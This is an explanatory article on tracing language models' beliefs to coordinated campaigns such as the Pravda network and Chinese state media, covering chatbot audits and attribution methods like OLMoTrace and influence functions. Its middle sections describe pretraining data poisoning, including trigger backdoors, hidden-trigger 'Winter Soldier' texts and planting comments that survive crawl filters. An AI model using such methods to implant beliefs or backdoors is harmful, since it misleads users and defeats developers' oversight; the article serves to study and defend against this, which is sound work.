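# Tracing a language model's beliefs to coordinated campaigns

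## What it means to trace a belief to a campaign

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one piece at a time, what should follow the text so far. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up many of the claims that the text repeats. Sometimes a claim appears on thousands of pages because one organiser put it there. Tracing a belief to a campaign means finding the training documents that caused the model to assert a claim, and then finding who was responsible for those documents. The documents and their origins together make up the belief's provenance.

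### How a claim gets into a model

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. A developer collects a corpus and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model itself is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given the opening of a document, the calculation yields a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor those predictions were: for each token that really came next, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then add up the results over the corpus. With θ for the weights and d for a document,

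L(θ) = − Σ (over documents d) Σ (over tokens w in d) log p_θ(w | the tokens before w in d)

The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training software takes a batch of documents, computes the gradient, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch. If a document contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931", the shift makes "1931" slightly more probable after "The bridge opened in". Each weight ends up as the sum of a very large number of these shifts, and nothing in the finished model records which shift came from which document.

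After pretraining, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on judgements about which of its answers are better. This post-training turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. It can change what the model asserts as well as its manner, so an investigator who finds nothing in the pretraining corpus still needs to check the post-training data.

Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks something. The software adds the pages it finds to the context, the text that the model processes before it answers, without changing the weights. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates tracing an answer to training data from tracing it to external data. In the paper's notation, an answer depends on the user's input x, the weights θ produced by training on a dataset T, and the external context E, which is empty when the model retrieves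 nothing.

The speed at which a new claim appears in a model's answers often shows that the model retrieved it rather than learned it in training. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, though most of the other topics the researchers tried did not catch on. Training a large commercial model takes months, so those answers almost certainly came from retrieved pages.

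Audits of chatbots can easily blur the difference between claims a model learned in training and claims it retrieved by search. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation to four search-connected chatbots and found that 5% of 416 responses supported the false claims. Citations of the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, came almost entirely from narrow prompts on matters that few other outlets had covered. A year later, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) counted 128 answers from each of two newer models and found that about 70% repeated a disputed or untrue claim published by sites that the Kremlin directs or that take its side. The Index chose topics for their lack of mainstream coverage, which probably explains much of the difference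 between the two results. Neither audit establishes what the models learned in training, because the models could look things up. A learned claim is harder to trace than a retrieved one, which comes from a page that someone can open.

### What counts as a belief

Here, a belief is a claim that a model asserts and relies on consistently across differently worded questions. This definition concerns behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes P if, when asked directly, "it consistently outputs P or text strings of similar content". *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) also requires correct answers about what P implies, so a system that believes eagles are birds should agree that eagles lay eggs. "Belief" is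 more suitable than "knowledge" because the claim may be false. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) also prefers "belief", but because its subject is the beliefs *of* models, as opposed to the knowledge *in* them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built the most demanding tests of whether a model relies on a claim enough to count as believing it. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on many generated documents that assert a chosen claim. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, where the usual figure is 350°F. They then looked for the claim in tasks that didn't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model over several turns of debate, and compared its internal activity on the implanted claim with its activity on true statements.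 Implanted claims that were false but plausible mostly passed these tests.

When the researchers only wrote the claim into the prompt, the model used it in its tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. This is a good reason to distinguish learned claims from retrieved ones. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's stated answers and its actions with an empty context and again after text has accumulated, and treats any difference as a shift in belief. Tracing a learned belief requires the empty-context measurement.

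Belief in this sense comes in degrees. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity. The model applied the law in physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Anyone tracing a belief therefore has to fix the test questions before starting. Many methods also need a single number to trace, which makes a narrower measure convenient. *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines belief as the model's preference between a true continuation of a prompt and a plausible false one. A preference on one prompt is easy to compute but weak evidence of belief until it holds across rewordings.

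### What counts as a coordinated campaign

A coordinated campaign is a set of many documents that promote a claim under common direction but appear to be, or are read as, separate sources. The claim can be true or false. For example, a health ministry that places the same accurate advice in a hundred local papers under local bylines is running a campaign.

Platform companies came to a similar view some years ago. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) set out Facebook's policy of acting against groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are. Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, noted that most of what such campaigns share "isn't provably false". Facebook instead identified them by their behaviour, above all by their concealment of the organiser. The organisers included governments, domestic groups and commercial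 companies.

The definition above is wider than Facebook's policy, which requires deception, because documents can pass for separate sources without anyone intending to fool a reader, let alone a model. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 *Nature* study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, examines the best-documented case, Chinese state media. They started from 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers had printed from government scripts, and added articles from a state-approved news app. They found long runs of words from this material in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64% of the Chinese portion) in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web crawls. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news domains, so a filter on official web addresses would miss most of them. Co-author Margaret Roberts says in UC San Diego's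 *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that the governments involved run their media systems with chatbots in mind.

Some firms and activists do post online to influence chatbots. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that moderators of a biohacking forum complained that sellers of peptides and hormone therapies were covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes an online community of 46,000 members devoted to feeding falsehoods to AI systems. Such groups once got a search engine's AI summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

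Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* identifies at least six sites, styled as local news, that a single Republican-aligned group runs. Reporters made the connection through disclosures in the sites' Facebook advertisements, not through the articles themselves. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes comparable sites that support Democrats. ChatGPT drew on some of these sites in its responses, but their origin remained unknown.

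Some cases are borderline. Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), an opinion piece by the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, discusses a review from 2000 that found Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup safe. They argue that internal emails show Monsanto employees largely drafted the review for three outside authors to sign, which the company denies. Health agencies then cited the review, and so did Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. The agencies' and Wikipedia's pages share an origin with the review, but they aren't part of a campaign because nobody directed the agencies or the Wikipedia editors.

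Ordinary news copying produces the same pattern on a much larger scale. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were wire-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and only 8 reproduced a press release. A search for duplicated text will therefore find news-agency stories far more readily than coordinated campaigns.

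### Three questions, and two parties who might answer them

A tracer has to establish three separate things:

- **Cause:** which training documents produced this output?
- **Common origin:** do those documents come from one organiser?
- **Survival:** would the model still hold the belief if its training had left them out?

Suppose a model generates the claim that a certain sweetener is harmless, and its training data contains 400 blog posts making the same claim, all commissioned by the manufacturer. The posts may closely resemble the model's answer and still have had little effect on it, so a text match isn't enough to establish cause. Even if the posts did affect the answer, their common origin would still have to be established, and it may be impossible to tell from the wording who paid for them.

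Whether the belief survives without the manufacturer's posts depends on what else is in the corpus. If the corpus also contains thirty independent laboratory studies supporting the claim, the model might well assert it without the posts. If there are no such studies, removing the posts might eliminate the belief. The test also has to remove all 400 posts together. Removing just one would probably change almost nothing, and someone who tested each post this way could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

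An investigator with access to the training data can search it, and one who also has the model's weights can compute gradients or train a second model on a reduced corpus. Outsiders rarely have that access, and Waight and colleagues note that the exact training data of widely used commercial models is unknown. Even without access to the model, however, outsiders can sometimes establish common origin from domain registrations, advertising disclosures or leaked emails.

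A user can also ask the model itself where it got a claim, but its reply is another prediction from the same weights, and pretraining includes no step that ties such replies to the documents the claim came from. The model can therefore give a plausible citation for a claim it learned elsewhere. To make these reports trustworthy, developers would have to train the model to report its sources, for instance by attaching a source tag naming each document's origin during training. Pang and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that infer provenance after the fact from methods that embed markers beforehand. Inferring provenance works on existing models but yields only probabilities. Embedding markers gives firmer answers but requires the developer to change how it prepares data or trains the model.

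### Why independence matters

Common origin matters because copies are poor evidence. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and a witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the witness's report multiplies the odds by 3, the likelihood ratio, giving 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If two more witnesses of the same quality looked into the matter separately and also report the claim, each report multiplies the odds by 3 again, giving 27 to 9, or 75%.

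Now suppose the second and third reports merely reprint the first. Once the first exists, the reprints are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they don't change the odds.

| Reports seen | Probability if witnesses are independent | Probability if all copy one witness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |

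Ten independent witnesses would push the figure above 99.9%, while ten thousand copies leave it at 25%. Much real reporting falls between these two cases. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that separate, error-prone reports from a shared source each add some evidence, in decreasing amounts, so the effective number of sources can be well below the number of reports.

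Some models treat copies of a report in their prompt as confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed several models 80 false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims when the prompt contained one news report and 71% when it contained three identical reprints from different outlets. The larger phi4 went from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that the reprints were all one wire story didn't significantly change either model's acceptance rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same note, accepted none of the claims, so a model can discount copies when told which reports are copies.

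Those models were reading the reports in a prompt. In pretraining, the loss given earlier has no explicit step that discounts copies. It is a sum over documents, so a text that appears a thousand times contributes a thousand identical terms. At any given setting of the weights, their combined gradient is a thousand times that of one copy. The gradient shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the text, regardless of who wrote it. A reworded copy is less predictable, so it produces a larger gradient than another exact copy would.

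Developers can remove duplicates before training, which helps against verbatim reprints, but rewording gets around this filtering. Metales and colleagues tested a near-duplicate detector that caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had rewritten.

Even without an explicit step, models may learn on their own to give copied text somewhat less weight. Agency credits and stock phrases are signs of copying, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that models respond to at least some forms of dependence among the messages they process. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts between training documents by how often each claim appears, or by which sources look trustworthy. An organiser can repeat a claim across many pages and, with some care, make those pages look trustworthy.

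## How campaign text reaches a model's weights

A published page can reach a language model's weights only after a crawler finds it and saves a copy, software extracts the readable text, and the text passes the developer's filters before training. A campaign loses material at each step. The text that remains may change the model's answers only slightly, and later training can undo part of the change.

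The Pravda network is the campaign that people most often connect with chatbots. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. The network republishes Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites in bulk, and produces nothing original. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the EU sanctioned in July 2025.

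Few people seem to read these sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one English-language site averages 955 visitors a month. Such low traffic is one reason researchers suspect the network exists mainly to fill search results and training data. But we can't infer from the network's size or purpose how much of its text ends up in either.

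### What survives crawling and filtering

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves roughly two billion web pages in each monthly release. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched it for known influence operations. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports about 40,000 archived pages from Pravda's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site grew much faster than its archived portion, so the crawler was still missing most of the new pages.

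DFRLab concludes that this material "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The number of pages alone doesn't support such a firm prediction. Forty thousand pages are a tiny part of the archive, and their effect depends on how many developers keep them and how much else the archive contains about the same subjects.

A page can also be in the archive without its text. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through their own sites. Those sites load their articles with JavaScript, probably for reasons unrelated to AI. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, and when DFRLab checked several of the archived pages, it found no article text. Press releases on the same domains don't depend on JavaScript, so their text was archived.

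In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text that outsiders post as public comments on web pages is lost at each stage on the way to a training dataset. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced those comments with test passages in saved copies of the pages, leaving the live sites unchanged, and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

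| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of all crawled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together passed 5.5% of what remained after extraction. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so passing depended mostly on the page as a whole and not on the inserted passage. Removing duplicate documents did not affect survival.

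The final figure, 0.13%, is the chance that a randomly chosen crawled page has comments and that text inserted in them reaches the finished dataset. For text already in a comment section, the first row doesn't apply and the chance is about 4%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). A campaign would have to reach every page with comments to match the 0.13% figure.

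These rates also apply to only one route and one pipeline. The Pravda network owns its sites, so it doesn't depend on comment sections. Much of the loss at the language filter occurs because the pipeline favors English pages, so a dataset in another language would keep a different selection. Commercial developers may filter more or less strictly. Some websites also block automated posting in ways that a saved copy doesn't reveal, which would make the 3.4% too high.

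Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's beliefs survived this rewriting, while cruder kinds of planted text did not. Rewriting can therefore keep a campaign's claim but discard its wording, which makes the source harder to find later by text search.

### Memorised wording as evidence of training

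When a developer hasn't published a model's training data, outsiders can give the model the opening of a document and see whether it continues with the original words. A long, distinctive match is good evidence that the model was trained on the text.

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not gone through post-training. One test used a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that promoted a false story about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. Given the first sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times during 2023.

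DFRLab ran the same test on a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, and could not get the model to reproduce any of its text, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from the site. Meta's filters may have removed the pages. The model may also have trained on them without memorising the wording, since models memorise only a small part of what they process. A completion test can't distinguish these explanations, so the result doesn't show that Doppelgänger had no effect.

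DFRLab could not test Pravda's own effect because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Few newer base models of similar size are publicly available. Pravda also copies its material, so even a newer model that reproduced a passage from a Pravda page might have learned it from the original RT article or Telegram post.

A model can also recite a text without believing it. One that can complete the RT article might still reject the laboratory story when a user asks about it directly.

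### How much text it takes

The widely quoted figure of 250 documents to poison a language model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training data, designed to make it produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

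DFRLab cites this result as a reason to worry about propaganda in training data. But the experiment tested a triggered behaviour, not a belief. The model behaved normally unless the trigger appeared, and ordinary documents contained little to counteract its response to the trigger. Many documents usually contradict a campaign's claim about a war or a vaccine. A claim on a subject that almost nobody else covers might have just as little to counteract it as the trigger did, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that. They did find that further training on clean text gradually weakened a related attack that made a model switch from English to German.

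Graf and colleagues tested for something closer to a belief, a preference for one company over a rival. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers then tested each model on 20 pairs of statements that it had not trained on. The statements in each pair were identical except for the company names, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the one praising the favoured company. Models trained without these passages did so between 51% and 57% of the time.

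They then put every model through instruction tuning, a form of post-training that uses sample conversations. None of these conversations contained the planted text. The table shows the rise in percentage points over a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (weights) | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
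| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, a hundredfold increase in planted text less than doubled the effect in the largest model. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the effect grew with model size, probably in part because the larger models trained on more text overall. That rate comes to about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and about 520,000 for the largest. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of planted documents matters more than their share, but the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text because the two rise together.

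Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted passages had no question-and-answer labels, the 1.3-billion-weight model kept none. The trend may not hold for commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger and go through much longer post-training. The scores also don't show whether tuning erased the preference or only made it less visible in a chat format. Tracing a belief therefore calls for testing the base model too, where one is available, because the assistant built from it may show only faint signs of what the model learned in pretraining.

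### Chinese state media, from corpus to answers

Unlike Graf and colleagues, who planted their text, Waight and colleagues used six linked studies to follow real state-coordinated text. Theirs is the most complete account so far of a government's media output affecting language models.

Their first study searched CulturaX and found matches in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times the number of documents that Chinese-language Wikipedia supplies. The match rate varied widely by subject. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword, while among documents about soccer or the weather it stayed close to the average. A model learns about Xi Jinping mainly from documents that mention him, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for political beliefs.

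In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested several commercial models for memorised wording. They gave the models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. Co-author Solomon Messing later repeated the test on current models and found much higher rates.

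In the third study the researchers changed the training data themselves. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date;
- a random sample of other Chinese web text from CulturaX.

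Each version then received ordinary post-training in English. The researchers gave each version 144 prompts about China, written in Chinese, and compared its answers with those of the model before the extra pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three sets shifted answers in that direction, but the scripted articles shifted them most. The unscripted articles covered the same events, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the two sets to subject matter alone.

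After training on ten times as many articles, the version trained on scripted news answered "Is China an autocracy?" by saying no and calling China a democratic country. The original model and the version trained on general web text both said that China was autocratic. The effect carried over to prompts in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less strongly to Korean, whose writing shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese.

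This effect survived post-training, whereas most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models did not. Several differences between the two designs could explain this. At the end of pretraining, Waight and colleagues trained only on the chosen articles, in a model whose training data contained little other Chinese text to offset them. Their post-training was in English, while the test prompts were in Chinese. A commercial developer mixes such articles with everything else. The third study therefore shows that this text can shift a model, but it isn't a good guide to how far any particular commercial model has shifted.

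For commercial models, the researchers compared answers across languages. If Chinese training data carries the state's influence, a model should answer the same question more favourably to the state in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants read translated pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of the prompt. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the share was higher for larger models, at 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

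The sixth study covered countries beyond China, 37 in all, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. In his replication on current models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourability. The evidence is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may write more favourably about their government out of fear or sincere approval, regardless of scripted news. Censorship also removes criticism without adding any campaign text.

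Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on all six together. The combined evidence strongly supports the claim that state control of the media affects what models say, but it does not yet trace any single belief to its source. The later studies measure general favourability towards a government, and none of them connects a particular answer from a commercial model to particular documents.

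### Why chatbot audits disagree

Most of the public argument about Russian propaganda in AI relies on a simpler method, asking chatbots about false claims and counting the bad answers. The share of bad answers ranges from under 10% to about 70%. Besides the NewsGuard report and the audits by Alyukov and colleagues and the Global Disinformation Index, two recent studies stand out. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro summarise a much larger study that they published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026.

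| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each in three styles, to ten chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.55% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin disinformation, to four chatbots | Supporting the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| NPR | 15 false claims, each in two styles, to six chatbots | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | About a quarter of answers |
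| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little mainstream coverage, to two models | Repeating the claim, even when the answer disputed it | 70% and 71% of 128 answers each |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news, to five models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% of nearly 90,000 answers |

The choice of questions accounts for much of the spread in results. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user trying to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Another third were worded as if the false claim were true. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the report for using these kinds of prompts and for not publishing the full set. Of the 34 answers in their audit that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from prompts borrowed from NewsGuard, and only four used the Pravda link to support the false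 claim.

The definition of a bad answer matters nearly as much. The Global Disinformation Index counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it went on to dispute it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%. Those are roughly 20% and 34% of all 128 answers, much closer to NewsGuard's figure than the headline 70% is.

Chance can also skew the results of small audits. The Index asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Their larger sample does give a far steadier average, but an average over 6,000 questions can be low while the rate on neglected subjects is high. Their results and the Index's are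 compatible if chatbots do well on subjects with good sources and badly on subjects without them. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher quoted by NPR, found this pattern in a working paper.

The chatbots in these audits could generally search the web, and many of the claims were probably too recent to have come from training. Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye on 19 July 2026, and by August Mistral Large described it as fact. The claims NPR tested first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and its testers collected the answers in mid-July. In cases like these, the chatbot almost certainly found the claim by searching the web.

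An answer without a citation may still have come from a search rather than the weights. In the Index's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, and only one of them produced citations. The Index also blocked 191 state-aligned sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block, and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The model may have found the same claims on other sites, followed the wording of the question or relied on something it had learned. The comparison includes too few answers to show which.

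A low score is also poor evidence about the weights, because a chatbot that finds a fact-check online may correct a claim that it would repeat with search switched off. To test for a learned belief, an auditor would have to switch off search, choose claims that circulated before the model's training data ends, and ask about each in several wordings. A model that still asserted a claim would have learned it somewhere, but the auditor could not tell from its answers whether it had learned the claim from Pravda's copies, the RT originals or newspapers that had reported it in good faith.

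## Scoring single documents by text match and by influence

An auditor who has a model's training data can score each document for its contribution to a given answer, which is called data attribution. The simplest method is to search the data for text that resembles the answer, which doesn't require access to the model. Influence functions instead estimate how the answer would change if a document had counted slightly less in training. They require the model's weights as well as the data, and far more computation.

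### Searching for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the complete training data of the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes it. For the largest of these models, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool takes in a model's response and returns passages from it, along with training documents that contain those passages word for word. It works in four steps:

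1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer such stretch. A match can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. For each stretch, multiply together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Keep the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
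4. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the response as a whole.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response because the tool keeps a sorted index of the corpus and can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. If a campaign repeats a sentence across thousands of pages, the tool displays only ten of them, although the underlying index can count them all.

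The ranking in the last step uses BM25, a standard text-search score. It takes in a query and a document, and adds up a contribution from each query word w:

BM25(query, d) = Σ (over words w in the query) rarity(w) × c(w) (k + 1) / (c(w) + k (1 − b + b × length(d) / average length))

Here c(w) is the number of times w occurs in document d, rarity(w) is higher for words that few documents contain, and k and b are constants. The fraction levels off as c(w) grows, so repeating a word a hundred times adds little to a page's score. The length term stops long documents from scoring higher just because they contain more words. BM25 can match a document without an exact phrase, but only if the document shares words with the query.

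Embedding retrieval relaxes that requirement too. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This method can find a paraphrase that BM25 would miss.

Exact matching is easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15. Rewording a campaign's articles would probably have a similar effect.

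As Liu and colleagues warn, a match also doesn't show that the document caused the output. The model may have assembled the sentence from common phrases, and a fact-check that quotes a false claim to refute it can match the claim as closely as the original page.

A document can also cause an output without containing any of it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. They added texts, making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, that were built to push the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would. The probability that a model trained without these texts would match the secret responses equally well was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

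The secret sequences were random strings of tokens, and the researchers needed to know the model's architecture. Ordinary campaign articles are nothing like this, so the experiment isn't evidence that campaigns routinely work this way. But it proves that a search for a model's output can return nothing even when particular documents caused that output. To find such documents, an investigator has to compare their effects on the weights.

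### Deriving the influence function

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model's output when the model is retrained without one document. Retraining once per document is impossible for a corpus of billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. The derivation below follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

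Let the corpus contain n documents, d₁ to dₙ. Let ℓ(d, θ) be the loss on document d when the model has weights θ, and let θ* be the weights that minimize the average loss over the corpus.

**Reweight one document.** Give document d a small extra weight ε, and let θ_ε be the best weights for this altered corpus:

θ_ε = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(dᵢ, θ) + ε ℓ(d, θ)

When ε = 0, θ_ε = θ*. When ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing the document.

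**Find the shift in the weights.** At a minimum the gradient is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights,

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(dᵢ, θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(d, θ_ε) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so its rate of change as ε varies must also be zero. Let θ′ be the rate at which the best weights move as ε increases from 0. Then

H θ′ + ∇ℓ(d, θ*) = 0, and so θ′ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d, θ*)

H is the Hessian of the average loss, a square table with one row and one column for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves. H⁻¹ is its inverse. A document's gradient moves the weights much less in directions where the loss curves steeply than in directions where it is nearly flat, because moving them in a steep direction would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

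**Project the shift onto the query.** Let f(θ) be the loss on the answer being traced, that is, −log p_θ(answer | question). The gradient ∇f(θ*) gives the sensitivity of this loss to each weight. Multiplying each weight's sensitivity by that weight's shift and adding up the results, which the symbol ᵀ denotes, gives the rate of change of f. Setting ε = −1/n then gives the estimated effect of removal:

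f(without d) − f(with d) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d, θ*)

A positive value means that removing the document would make the answer less probable, so the document supported it.

For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight, θ, and its four "documents" are the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, with a loss of ½(θ − number)² on each. The best weight is the average, 1, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 4 will shift the weight by ¼ × (1 − 4) = −0.75, but retraining on the three zeros shifts it by −1. With a thousand documents, the formula would be off by only 0.1%, because removing one document would change the training set much less.

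### Making the formula affordable

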